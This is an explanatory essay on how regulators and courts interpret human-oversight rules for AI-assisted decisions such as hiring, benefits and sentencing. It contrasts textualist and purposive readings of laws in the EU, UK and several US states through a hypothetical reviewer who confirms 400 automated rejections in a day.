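# How regulators and courts should read AI oversight rules whose purpose is unstated

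## What oversight rules require and what they leave unsaid

An oversight rule is a legal rule about the part a human plays in a decision made with AI or other automation. Some oversight rules require an organisation to have a person check the machine's output before acting on it. Others impose duties, such as giving notice or hearing an objection, only when no person took a real part in the decision. The rules cover decisions about jobs, loans, medical benefits, bail and parole. They apply mainly to the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system to make or support decisions, rather than the one that built it.

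The most familiar oversight rule is in the EU's 2016 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". In the United States, most rulemaking is more recent and happens at the state level. Dozens of states are pursuing "human-in-the-loop" mandates, according to the trade publication PYMNTS, and several have copied a 2024 California law that bars insurers from using AI alone to deny medical benefits.

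Legislators usually require a human to take part but seldom specify what the human is there to achieve, so whoever applies the rule has to interpret it without a stated aim. A textualist reading takes the ordinary meaning of the words in context and does not appeal to an aim the words do not express. A purposive reading looks for the rule's aim in its text, structure, preamble and history, and interprets the rule to achieve that aim. The two readings are most likely to lead to different results when a human was present but did very little.

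### The range of wording

American drafters have not settled on a vocabulary for human oversight. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026) surveys state and federal bills and finds that some prohibit businesses from "solely relying" on AI, while others make a human the "final" decision-maker. Still others call for "oversight", "significant oversight", "review", "meaningful review", "affirmative review", "involvement" or "intervention". It is rarely clear whether drafters who wrote "meaningful review" meant to require more than those who wrote "review".

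Khan sorts the bills into four categories. Simple human review bills require the least, only that a human be somewhere in the process. "Worker-in-command" bills also let the worker reject, modify or override the output. A California bill on critical infrastructure, for example, would give workers "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. Another category gives more weight to the worker's own evaluation. A Washington bill of this kind would stop schools from disciplining students based on an algorithm's prediction without an independent human investigation. The last category reserves specific tasks for people. An Illinois nursing bill lists assessments, care plans and triage among the tasks AI may not do.

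The categories differ in how much they leave to the interpreter. A simple review bill leaves nearly everything. A worker-in-command bill specifies what the reviewer may do, but a reviewer who may override the machine and never does has arguably complied. The drafters of the California infrastructure bill seem to have recognized this problem, since an earlier version included a provision, later removed, that prohibited performance metrics that might pressure workers into accepting the model's recommendations. Bills that require an independent investigation come closest to describing what the reviewer must do.

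Wording can also change between versions of a single bill. Under the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool*, a 2025 section, nobody may make decisions on matters such as pre-trial release, sentencing or parole "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". One draft before the Virginia General Assembly barred officials from making a tool's recommendation the "sole basis" for a decision, but let the tool inform a "final decision" so long as a human made it. Another draft required "human oversight", which it defined as a qualified person reviewing and approving the tool's output before anyone uses it. The enacted rule instead requires "involvement", which could cover anything from writing the judgment to being present when it is made.

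### Two kinds of rule

Oversight rules work in two ways, and a phrase such as "human involvement" has very different effects in each.

A scope condition is an oversight rule that exempts a decision from a law if humans are sufficiently involved in making it. California's privacy regulations contain one. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the regulations cover a tool only if a business uses its output to make a decision "without human involvement". The regulations define human involvement as requiring a reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, to review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to make or change the decision. A business whose reviewers meet that standard is exempt from the regulations' duties on automated decisions. Another law firm, Ogletree Deakins, describes this to employers as the "human involvement"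 exception, and as a way to "avoid the burdensome compliance activities" that would otherwise follow.

A review duty is an oversight rule that requires a human to review, supervise or make the decision. Khan gives the example of a 2026 Washington law that requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit. An insurer cannot avoid that law by adding human review, because review is what the law requires.

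Suppose an enforcer accepts a glance at the screen as human involvement. Under a scope condition, none of the law's protections then apply. The person affected may get no notice, explanation or chance to object, and may never learn that a machine was involved. Under a review duty, the law's other requirements still apply, but the duty no longer requires any real review.

A strict reading also affects scope conditions and review duties differently. A company that fails a scope condition is covered by the law, and is probably in breach of every duty it had thought it could ignore. If the law permits automated decisions of that sort, the company can then dismiss the reviewer, automate openly and comply with the remaining duties. A company that fails a review duty must review properly. Scope conditions therefore create a particular temptation to use the least human involvement that will count.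 Khan found a stark example in bills under which any human review of, say, a healthcare document removes the duty to disclose that AI was used. Khan warns that even a cursory review can become an "escape clause".

Many laws contain both kinds of rule. Article 22 of the GDPR limits its scope to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and gives people a right to human intervention in some of the automated decisions it permits. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies where a machine's output "materially influence[s]" a decision, and lets people request "meaningful human review" of a bad outcome.

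California's SB 947 becomes operative in July 2027. As CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains, it bars employers from using an automated system as the sole basis for disciplining or firing someone. If the employer "primarily relies" on the system, a human must corroborate the result from the underlying data or other supporting information, such as personnel files, work product or witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate it, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not act on it. This review duty is demanding, but it applies only when the employer relies primarily on the system. An employer who can show that a manager's own judgement came first, with the software in support, does not have to corroborate anything under this rule, so most disputes may be about what counts as "primarily".

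### Three kinds of silence

Oversight rules can be silent about their purpose in three ways, and each leaves the interpreter with a different problem.

Some rules, such as Virginia's requirement that a human be involved, state no purpose. The bill's sponsor, Delegate Cliff Hayes, did give reasons, but in remarks to the radio station WVTF. As quoted in its *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025), he wanted to ensure fairness and accountability, prevent over-reliance on tools that may be biased or opaque, and keep human judgement central where someone's liberty is at stake. Textualist and purposive readers disagree about whether a court should give any weight to a sponsor's remarks. Article 22 of the GDPR also states no reasons, but its interpreters can consult the recitals. These are numbered paragraphs in the preamble of an EU law that give reasons and guide interpretation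 but do not bind by themselves.

Other rules state a purpose too general to decide cases. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 14*, human oversight of high-risk systems must aim to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". That aim does not settle how many files one person may review in a day. The article comes closer to the practical problem when it mentions automation bias, the tendency of people to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Regulators can be just as general. When a commenter complained that California's definition of automated decision-making technology was too broad, the California Privacy Protection Agency replied in *FSOR Appendix B* that its definitions served the statute's purpose, "to protect consumer privacy". That purpose is little help in deciding whether a reviewer spent long enough on a file.

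A rule may have several purposes without ranking them, and this omission is the hardest to notice. Khan lists three aims that people commonly attach to a human in the loop: public trust, protection against machine errors, and preserving the "human element". Unions and labour advocates add a fourth, protecting workers who might lose their jobs. The conflict between these aims becomes clear only when someone has to test a particular review process. Suppose an insurer's reviewers reverse more correct outputs than wrong ones. If the rule is meant to reduce errors, the insurer should discourage them from overriding the machine, but doing so would defeat a rule meant to keep human judgement central. A rule meant to protect jobs is satisfied as long as the reviewers stay employed, even if they approve everything. A regulator or court that picks one of these aims is making a choice that the legislature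 left open.

### Who interprets first

Enforcement differs by country and by statute. In the EU, data protection authorities enforce the GDPR. In US states, the attorney general or a specialised agency usually enforces the law. Courts become involved when an enforcer sues, a company challenges a penalty, or an affected person brings a private suit where the law allows one.

Two of the newest US laws create no new private right to sue. Colorado's gives enforcement to the attorney general alone, although people can still bring claims under existing discrimination law. The successive versions of SB 947 collected in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that an earlier version would have let workers sue for damages. The legislature dropped this and changed the Labor Commissioner's role from one the bill "would require" to one it "would authorize". Public prosecutors may also bring cases, and the civil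 penalty is $500 per violation.

Where private suits are unavailable or rare, a regulator will nearly always be the first to interpret the rule. Legislatures often plan for this. Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules on human review by 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect. The British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* treats a decision as "solely" automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", which broadly means involvement that could change the outcome. Ministers may specify by regulation which cases count as meaningful involvement.

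Regulators also interpret the rules less formally, in guidance for the public. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that processing is automated when it happens "without human intervention". This helps lay readers, but it replaces one undefined phrase with another, and a company could take it to mean that any human intervention is enough.

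There is also a practical reason for regulators to come first. A rejected applicant who receives a letter cannot see how long anyone looked at the file, what was on the screen, or how often that reviewer disagrees with the software. The deployer holds those records, and a regulator with investigative powers is far better placed to get them. Criminal justice is a likely exception. A Virginia defendant who objects to the use of an AI tool at sentencing is already in front of a judge, who may have to decide what "involvement" means without a regulator's guidance.

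Organisations design their procedures around these early readings, often years before an appeal court interprets the same words. If the court disagrees, organisations may already have made many decisions under the wrong standard.

### Four hundred rejections

Suppose a company uses software to screen job applications. The software marks some for rejection, and a human reviewer must confirm each rejection before the company sends it. In one eight-hour day the reviewer goes through 400 rejections, which allows 72 seconds for each with no breaks. The reviewer changes four and confirms the rest, so the override rate (the share of machine outputs that the reviewer changes) is one per cent.

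If the rule requires the "involvement" of a human, the company obeyed it, because a human took part in all 400 decisions. If it requires a human "final decision", the company also obeyed it, because the reviewer had the last word each time. California's three-part definition is harder to apply. The four changes suggest that the reviewer had the authority to alter an outcome, but they don't show whether the reviewer opened the other 396 applications or looked only at a score.

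The numbers are ambiguous too. Seventy-two seconds is plenty of time to confirm that an applicant lacks a required licence, but very little time to judge ten years of work history. An override rate of one per cent could result from software that is right 99 times in 100 or from a tired reviewer who has learned to click "confirm".

The effect of deciding that the reviewer did enough depends on the kind of rule. If the rule is a scope condition, none of the 400 applicants would get the protections the law gives to people judged by a machine. If it is a review duty, the company would have owed them no better review than the one they got.

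## What a human reviewer might be for

Whether the reviewer of the 400 rejections did enough depends on what the reviewer was there to do. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, identify nine roles a lawmaker might have in mind. The person might correct the system, take over when it breaks down, give reasons, protect the dignity of those affected, answer for the result, show that somebody has done something about automation, slow the process, keep a job, or help users deal with the system. One person can fill several of these roles, and some roles have nothing to do with making better decisions.

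These roles require different powers. A reviewer meant to correct errors must be able to change the result. A reviewer meant to explain decisions must understand how the machine reached them, but need not be able to change them. Crootof and colleagues observe that a powerless reviewer may be enough if the role is only to take the blame. *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (Davidovic, 2025) makes a related argument about weapons. Most policy proposals on AI weapons rely on "meaningful human control", but people can exert control in various ways, and a workable policy needs a careful taxonomy of them.

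### Taking part in a decision and supervising a system

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish two roles that the phrase "human in the loop" tends to blur. A person is part of a decision if it cannot take effect without their contribution. A person supervises a system if it produces decisions by default and the person can step in to prevent, modify or override them. Baum and Laux compare the first person to a gate and the second to a switch. Software that acts only after a human approves has a gate, while software that gives a human a limited time to veto has a switch. The two may look alike on a screen, but if the human leaves the desk, only the software with the switch keeps acting.

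By this test the recruitment reviewer is part of all 400 decisions, however little thought the reviewer gives them, because the company sends no rejection without a confirmation. Full supervision requires more. Baum and Laux say it takes a person with the preparation and position to monitor the system and substantially reduce its risks. They read the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR as calling for a person inside the decision, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act as calling for a supervisor. They argue that a good supervisor may protect people better than a formal sign-off does.

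Supervisors can also watch the system live, check its records every day or week, or set limits before it runs. A weekly audit may lead to better software, but it comes too late for the applicants already rejected. If the person whose approval keeps the process moving also audits it, they may lack the distance to criticise it. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent overseer at another level of the organisation.

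### Catching errors and preventing harm

Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system, MIDAS, that could accuse people of fraud with no human involvement. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check, then began taking tax refunds and wages from those who did not reply. As Crootof and colleagues recount, an audit later found that 93 per cent of the accusations made without a human reviewer were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those where one took part. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a human in every finding of fraud. Review probably helped, although 44 per cent is still a very high error rate and the reviewed cases may have differed from the others to begin with.

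Reviewers may also look for bias. Police officers in Europe check AI analyses of airline passenger records before deciding whom to investigate, partly on the theory that people can offset the system's biases. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) lists the usual doubts: the officers may rely too much on the system, or have too little time or knowledge to challenge it.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues that for tasks people and machines can both do, the machine often makes fewer mistakes, and a reviewer who overrides it will introduce errors as well as remove them. In one study Huq cites, probation officers' overrides of a risk assessment tool made the predictions less accurate overall. Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which must at a minimum come from a system that avoids flawed training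 data and meets the industry's usual standards of performance.

Huq's argument means that a reviewer's value has to be proved, though it does not show that review always fails. The argument also creates a problem for reading a review duty as a rule about errors alone, because with a sufficiently accurate machine, the best way to reduce errors would be to remove the reviewer, which the duty forbids.

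### Justice in the individual case

Some defenders of human review would keep it even if the machine were more accurate. They hold that each case deserves to be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls this individual justice and argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. A system that learns from past cases generalises from them by design, so giving it more data would not make its assessments individual in this sense.

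Software that estimates the risk of a treatment, for example, may assume that a blood transfusion is available if something goes wrong. Crootof and colleagues point out that a physician who knows the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse a transfusion should question the estimate. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher who learns that a failing student is caring for siblings at home and extends the deadlines. *Proceduralizing control and discretion* describes the same role for officials' discretion in legal decisions, where it supplies proportionality and common sense and prevents gross miscarriages of justice.

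A reviewer has less room for discretion when the law fixes the criteria in advance. Huq notes that rules on matters such as benefits often contain a closed list of relevant facts, so an unusual circumstance outside the list cannot change the decision. The same is largely true when a reviewer decides whether an applicant holds a required licence. The argument for human review based on individual justice is therefore strongest where the decision depends on an open standard, such as whether someone is suitable for a job. Huq also disputes the contrast between person and machine, since a machine can be given evidence about an individual and a human can rely on generalisations.

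### Respect for the person judged

Another argument is that letting a machine make an important decision about someone treats that person as an object. The privacy scholar Lee Bygrave, whom Crootof and colleagues cite, worries about people's "data shadows" displacing the people themselves. This view is especially influential in Europe. Jones, in *The Right to a Human in the Loop*, describes how Europeans insist on treating human involvement as a fundamental right.

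Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the argument, in which a human's involvement is respectful in itself, from a weaker one, in which it is respectful because of what the human does, such as listening or taking account of circumstances. Under the strong form, almost any human is enough for compliance, including one who approves everything. The weaker form requires the human to do such work, but much of it already falls under individual justice or the right to contest.

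Huq doubts that people are reliably more respectful than machines. A benefits claimant may have to expose personal failings to a powerful stranger who decides in a hurry and may dislike the claimant. An impersonal system could be less humiliating. Huq mentions a therapy chatbot whose users "don't feel judged", but describes such examples as suggestive rather than conclusive. Whether people feel respected probably depends on the setting, and an enforcer could ask them.

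### Someone to answer for the outcome

An AI system has no legal personality, so a victim cannot sue it and a penalty cannot deter it. Corrêa and colleagues argue that human oversight addresses this problem by providing a person whom courts can hold responsible. For example, a doctor who reviews and confirms an AI diagnosis can answer for it.

Blaming a reviewer is fair only if the reviewer had some control. Crootof and colleagues would hold reviewers responsible when they have "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. Without these, the reviewer becomes what M.C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame and so protecting the system and the people who built or bought it.

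*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that failures in human-in-the-loop arrangements are often outside the human's control, and that the law should assign responsibility without "scapegoating". In 2017, for example, the destroyer USS *John McCain* collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. The captain had put an unreliable navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards, and the crew then lost track of which station was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and later installed a modified version of the same system on other destroyers.

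### A way to contest the decision

Governments that endorse a right to a human decision mean different things by it. *The right to human decision* describes three versions: a right to challenge an AI decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of AI decisions, and a right to exclude machines from certain decisions. Only the first depends on a review after the decision, and its rationale is that the affected person may have information that the machine and the first reviewer do not.

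Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose case the data scientist Cathy O'Neil described. Taylor was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only when a conscientious person looked into it. Huq accepts that the case is troubling but warns against designing a system around it. People with money or education may be more likely to appeal than people with good grounds, and reviewers will sometimes believe the wrong people. Huq would rather fix the data for everyone than correct cases one at a time, because individual corrections may delay the broader fix.

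But the two remedies are compatible. Huq accepts that individual reviews may help to reveal systemic faults, and an applicant wrongly refused housing needs an answer before the next version of the software is released. The applicant also needs reasons to contest the decision, but Crootof and colleagues warn that a reviewer who does not understand the machine's output can offer little more than a rationalisation after the fact.

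### Public legitimacy

People may accept a decision more readily if they believe a person made it. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. The same study found that it mattered far more whether someone had collected the data for that decision or a third party had aggregated it. A deployer that wants its decisions to be seen as legitimate might do better to change where its data comes from than to add a reviewer.

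The reassurance a human reviewer offers can also be false. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares loose talk of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because it makes a system sound safe without showing what effect the human has. *A Right to a Better Decision*, in The Regulatory Review, suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may in time give way to calls for decisions by AI. If so, a rule that rests on public acceptance alone would lose its justification.

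### Slowing the process down

A machine can do harm quickly and on a large scale, and requiring a human step limits the speed and scale of that harm. Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could curb high-frequency trading by requiring a person to approve each trade. Huq applies the idea to armed drones, where keeping a human involved might limit the number of attacks.

Delay is a crude tool, though, because it holds up deserved benefits as much as wrongful refusals, and a deployer can avoid it by hiring more reviewers or giving each file less time. A legislature that wanted only delay could impose a waiting period instead.

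### A test for each purpose

The tests in the table below, which no statute sets out, come from asking what a reviewer would need to serve each purpose and what an enforcer would expect to find if the reviewer had not served it.

| Purpose | Who reviews, and when | Information and power | Evidence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching errors and preventing harm | Someone who knows the subject and the system's usual mistakes; before harm occurs, in every case or in a large enough sample | Evidence besides the machine's output; power to change a decision or stop the system | Final decisions are no more accurate than the machine's own |
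| Individual justice | Someone with discretion; before the decision, in every case | The full file and the person's circumstances; power to depart from the output | Unopened files, or relevant circumstances that nobody considered |
| Respect | Someone who deals with the person directly; before the decision is final | The person's own account; power to act on it | Nobody heard or read what the person had to say |
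| Accountability | A named person with authority over the outcome; at the time of the decision | Enough information, time and power to decide otherwise | No name on record, or the name of someone who had no control |
| Contest | Someone who did not make the first decision; afterwards, on request | The reasons and any new evidence; power to reverse | No notice, no route to a reviewer, or appeals that only repeat the first output |
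| Legitimacy | Someone whom the public accepts as a proper decision-maker; at a point that people can see | Enough understanding to give true reasons | People lose confidence once they learn what the reviewer does |
| Slowing down | Anyone; before the decision takes effect | Power to hold a decision back | The process runs as fast as it would without a reviewer |

Suppose the recruitment company's records show that the reviewer opened only the four files that led to a change, and confirmed the other 396 based on a score on the screen.

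The review provides accountability, at least in its simple form, because a named person signed every rejection and evidently could refuse to. A stricter enforcer might object that nobody can fairly answer for such hurried judgements. The review fails to provide individual justice, because the reviewer did not read 396 of the files and so could not have weighed anything unusual in them.

It is unclear whether the review worked as a way to catch errors, because nobody knows how often the software was wrong. If it was wrong only about those four applicants, the reviewer caught every mistake. If it was wrong about 40, including those four, the reviewer missed nine in ten. If the four were correct rejections, the review made the results worse. The reviewer also saw only rejections, so could not catch any unsuitable applicant the software had let through.

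The other purposes divide in the same way. The process was certainly slower than software alone. A human was involved, which satisfies the strong form of respect, but no applicant got a hearing, which the weaker form requires. The right to contest depends on whether a rejected applicant can reach a second reviewer, which the day's figures don't show. Legitimacy depends largely on what the company tells people. A letter promising "careful review by our team" would mislead 396 of the applicants.

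### When purposes conflict

In 2005 the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines. Huq treats the guidelines as a simple algorithm and the judges' new discretion as human review of its results. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Some variation is to be expected if judges fit sentences to the individual, but people who want like cases treated alike will see it as a failure. The racial disparities are hard to defend on either view.

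Making a decision more legitimate can make it less accurate. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city gave up the tool in 2018 and went back to human decisions, and it found far fewer defective pipes.

A plan for unemployment rulings in Nevada puts several purposes of human review in conflict. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), AI would draft a recommendation from the hearing transcript and the evidence, cutting the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee would sign the ruling if they agreed with it and revise it if they didn't, and the department would investigate any discrepancy. The signature makes someone answerable for the ruling, and the investigations could expose faults in the system. But five minutes leaves little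 time to read a transcript, and a referee who knows that disagreement leads to an investigation has a reason to agree.

Where regulators do not want to rank the purposes themselves, Crootof and colleagues propose requiring designers and deployers to declare what the human is for. Regulators could apply lighter scrutiny to those who defend their answer well. They could fine those who refuse to answer or answer inaccurately, or presume that they acted in bad faith. An enforcer would then have a specific claim to test. But a deployer could choose whichever purpose its existing review already serves. The recruitment company, for example, would have good reason to choose accountability over individual justice.

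## How a textualist reads an oversight rule

A textualist judge faced with the 400 rejections would start by asking what the rule's words required and whether the company did it, rather than by choosing among the possible purposes of human review. Goldsworthy's *Legislative Intentions in Antonin Scalia's and Bryan Garner's Textualism* quotes a well-known definition from Scalia, the late Supreme Court justice, and Garner, a lexicographer. Under their "pure textualism", interpretation "begins and ends with what the text says and fairly implies".

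Nelson (2005) observes that no textualist wants to isolate statutory language from its context, and that no critic of textualism thinks the text unimportant. According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), textualists and purposivists both want judges to respect the legislature's supremacy but disagree about how. They disagree most when the legislature probably never anticipated the facts, and few legislators can have imagined a reviewer who gets through 400 files in a day.

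### Why the words come first

Manning (2006) argues in *What Divides Textualists from Purposivists?* that the two sides disagree because they put different kinds of context first. Textualists prioritize evidence about how a reasonable person uses words, and purposivists prioritize evidence about how a reasonable person solves problems. If a statute requires "review" of software, a textualist asks what people mean when they say someone reviewed a file, while a purposivist asks what harm unreviewed software does and how much review would prevent it.

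Manning defends the textualist order by arguing that statutes are often awkward compromises, and that legislators can fix the limits of a compromise only through its detailed wording. If judges later adjust the wording to suit the statute's apparent overall purpose, legislators cannot rely on the limits they negotiated.

California's SB 947 requires a human to corroborate software's result only if the employer "primarily relies" on the software. If an employer gives the software's score 40 per cent of the weight, a judge who decided that the law exists to protect workers from faulty software might still require corroboration. But the law's supporters may have had to accept the word "primarily" to win a vote, and the judge would then be undoing that concession.

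A textualist would give little or no weight to what Delegate Hayes told a radio station about Virginia's rule on AI in sentencing and parole, because the legislature did not enact the interview. But a textualist can use an aim written into the law itself, like the one in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, to choose between meanings that the law's other words allow.

### From ordinary meaning to the canons

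A textualist gives words their everyday meaning unless the context shows a technical one (Scalia and Garner, 2015, *A Dozen Canons of Statutory and Constitutional Text Construction*). In everyday use, to review something is to look it over to assess it. Words also keep the meaning they had when the legislature adopted them, so a deployer could not argue that "review" now means clicking "confirm" because everyone in the industry does that. Where a rule defines its own term, as California's regulations define human involvement, the judge applies the definition and reads the words in it the same way.

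The judge then turns to the surrounding text. The meaning of "reviewed by a natural person" depends on what the person must review. Reviewing an application involves reading it, while reviewing a score might involve only checking that it belongs to the right applicant. If another section requires the deployer to give the reviewer the whole file, the legislature probably expected the reviewer to use it.

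When the meaning is still in doubt, textualists use canons, which are presumptions about how to read legal texts. The surplusage canon presumes that every word has some effect. Virginia requires a "human decision-maker" to be involved, and if any human were enough, "decision-maker" would add nothing. On this reading, a clerk who only prints out the AI tool's recommendation would not count, because the clerk does not decide the case.

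Another canon presumes that a word has the same meaning throughout a statute and that a change of wording signals a change of meaning. SB 947 uses both "sole basis" and "primarily", so "sole" cannot mean "main". The New York State Legislature's *New York Data Privacy Act, Section 7*, part of an unenacted bill, has a similar contrast. It attaches duties to decisions "involving solely automated processing" and lets people who appeal obtain "meaningful human review". Because the drafters wrote "meaningful" for the appeal, a textualist would hesitate to read "meaningful" into "solely", and might conclude that even slight human involvement in the original decision avoids the duties.

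The canon can mislead when drafters were just being brief. The Colorado General Assembly defined "meaningful human review" in detail in its 2026 act, but allowed some schools to rely on an existing "human review and reconsideration process". It may have meant to hold those schools to a lower standard, or the phrase it used for them may be only a label, since the heading of the same section uses it for everyone. Scalia and Garner themselves say that no canon is absolute and that other principles may outweigh it.

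Under the omitted-case canon, a judge adds nothing to what the text states or reasonably implies. If a rule requires review and sets no minimum time, the judge cannot impose a five-minute minimum, but can still find that somebody spent too little time to have reviewed anything.

Finally, courts read penal rules narrowly under the rule of lenity, which gives a defendant the benefit of any serious doubt that remains after the judge has tried the other tools. The rule comes from criminal law, and lawyers disagree about how far it extends to civil fines. An employer facing SB 947's civil penalty could at least argue that any remaining doubt about what "primarily" means should count in its favour.

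### Three wordings applied to the 400 rejections

The recruitment company's records could show either of two working methods. A *quick reader* opens all 400 applications, reads each quickly, and assumes the software is right unless something stands out. A *score-checker* opens only the four applications that led to a change and relies on the score for the rest.

Suppose the rule requires each application to be "reviewed by a natural person" (a human, not a company) before a rejection. A reviewer who reads each application quickly complies, though perhaps badly, because the rule does not require a good review. A reviewer who checks only the score does not comply, because nobody can review an application without opening it. If the rule instead requires review of the "output", the reviewer who checks only the score has a much better argument that they complied.

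A New Jersey case about debt collection suggests how a court might treat very hasty review. In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, the federal judge McNulty (2014) considered a law firm that prepared its lawsuits almost entirely with software and non-lawyer staff, then had one lawyer approve them. The lawyer saw a draft complaint on one monitor and a summary of the debtor's data, with any warnings, on another. If all seemed well, the lawyer typed "GD", for "good", which added an electronic signature. The complaint against Bock was one of 673 that the lawyer reviewed that day, approving all but ten. Computer records showed that it was open for four seconds.

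The firm argued that consumer debt cases are simple and that its staff and computers had already checked this one. McNulty did not object to the automation and accepted that reasonable people could disagree about how much review is enough, but held that "a four-second scan is not it". The firm lost even though the lawyer had rejected about 1.5 per cent of that day's complaints, a slightly higher share than the recruitment reviewer changed.

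The case is only indirect authority for oversight rules, because the statute bans false or misleading representations in debt collection and does not mention review. Earlier courts had held that a lawyer misleads a debtor by sending a collection letter without meaningfully reviewing the case. But McNulty's approach to the statute's scope was textualist in one important respect. The judge saw "cogent policy arguments" for limiting that scope but still held that the language, as appeal courts had interpreted it, covered complaints filed in court, so keeping to the words produced the stricter result. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, the court later held that the lack of meaningful involvement by a lawyer had injured Bock enough to let the suit proceed.

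A textualist has two plausible readings of **"not based solely on automated processing"**. On one, the phrase describes the process, and a process with a human step is not solely automated. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), cites some support for this reading in Recital 71 of the UK GDPR. The recital describes "solely" as "without any human intervention", although recitals are only indicative. On this reading, both the quick reader and the score-checker would take all 400 decisions outside a scope condition with this wording.

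The other reading emphasizes the word "based". A decision is based on whatever the decider relied on, and in 396 cases the score-checker relied only on the software's score. So those decisions were based solely on automated processing, even though a human confirmed them. The UK data protection regulator, the ICO, reaches the same result on similar facts. In *Meaningful human involvement*, it treats rejections as solely automated when a manager merely glances at candidates the software has rated "red" before rejecting them.

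The second reading seems better, because it gives "based" a meaning of its own. Under that reading, the rule does not cover the quick reader, who looked at the applications as well as the scores. "Solely" is an extreme word, and a textualist cannot read it as "mostly" just because the software had most of the influence.

Colorado's definition of meaningful human review includes the phrase **"does not default to the system output."** To default to something is to accept it because one has not actively chosen anything else. The score-checker plainly defaulted, but a reviewer who agreed with the software 400 times could comply, because the phrase concerns how the reviewer reaches an answer, not how often the answer matches the machine's.

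The quick reader may have defaulted too. The definition separately requires the reviewer to consider relevant primary evidence, and under the surplusage canon a textualist presumes that the ban on defaulting adds something to that requirement. It would if it covered a reviewer who opens every file but starts by presuming the machine is right. So the quick reader, who satisfies both of the other wordings, could fail this one. The act requires this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a textualist must give effect to that limit too.

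If a rule requires a human to "decide", that person must have the power to choose otherwise. But people can decide on very little information, so the score-checker arguably decided all 400 cases. To "review" something is to look into it, but not necessarily to have the power to change it. If a law says only that a physician must review a denial of care, the insurer might argue that the physician need not be able to reverse it.

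### When a court must accept the regulator's reading

From 1984 to 2024, the *Chevron* doctrine required US courts to accept a federal agency's reading of an ambiguous statute it administered if that reading was permissible, even if the courts would have read the statute differently. The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). It held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how courts review agencies, requires judges to use independent judgement and that they may not defer to an agency "simply because a statute is ambiguous".

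Suppose a federal statute required "human review" of automated loan refusals, and an agency announced that a reviewer must open the applicant's file. Under *Chevron*, a court that found "review" ambiguous would have asked whether the agency's reading was permissible, but now it must ask whether that reading is the best one. The agency's view can still persuade the court, depending on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is, and it may be especially useful if the agency adopted it around the time of enactment. The Court has said that an agency's reading may be particularly informative when it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. Good evidence on how loan officers use scores would therefore support the agency's reading better than a mere preference for a strict rule.

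Congress can still let the agency decide the question. If the statute said "human review, as defined by regulations of the agency", a court would check that the definition was within that power and that the agency had reasoned properly. The Court added that words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" can give an agency flexibility. So "appropriate human review" might give a regulator more room than "human review" alone. Whether "meaningful" has the same effect is an open question.

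SCOTUSblog expects these disputes to become textualist ones, and notes that once a court has found the single best meaning, it stays fixed. Without delegated authority, a regulator could not tighten its reading of "review" as evidence about automation bias accumulated. However, Lucero (2026), in *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*, reports the Justice Department's view that appeal courts have mostly upheld agencies' readings so far, although the department defends agencies in court and has an interest in saying so. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End* (2025) found those courts diverging on how much weight an agency's view deserves.

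Most American oversight rules are state laws, and Thomson Reuters' *States retreat from judicial deference creates leverage in tax disputes* notes that *Loper Bright* is a precedent only in federal law. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* counts 22 states whose courts tend to defer to agencies, seven where they may defer, six where they may give an agency's view some weight, and 15 where they do not defer. That count is already becoming outdated. The *State deference map* from the Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns against deference, records new laws ending it in Alabama, Georgia and South Carolina in 2026.

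The same reading by a regulator could therefore be upheld in one state and rejected in another. According to the foundation, Illinois courts find an agency's long-standing and reasonable reading almost as persuasive as a court's own. Texas courts may consider an agency's reading but may not defer to it. In Missouri and Oklahoma, courts that still have doubts in a case involving an agency must prefer a reasonable reading that limits the agency's power and maximises individual liberty. That would usually help a deployer that a regulator is trying to fine.

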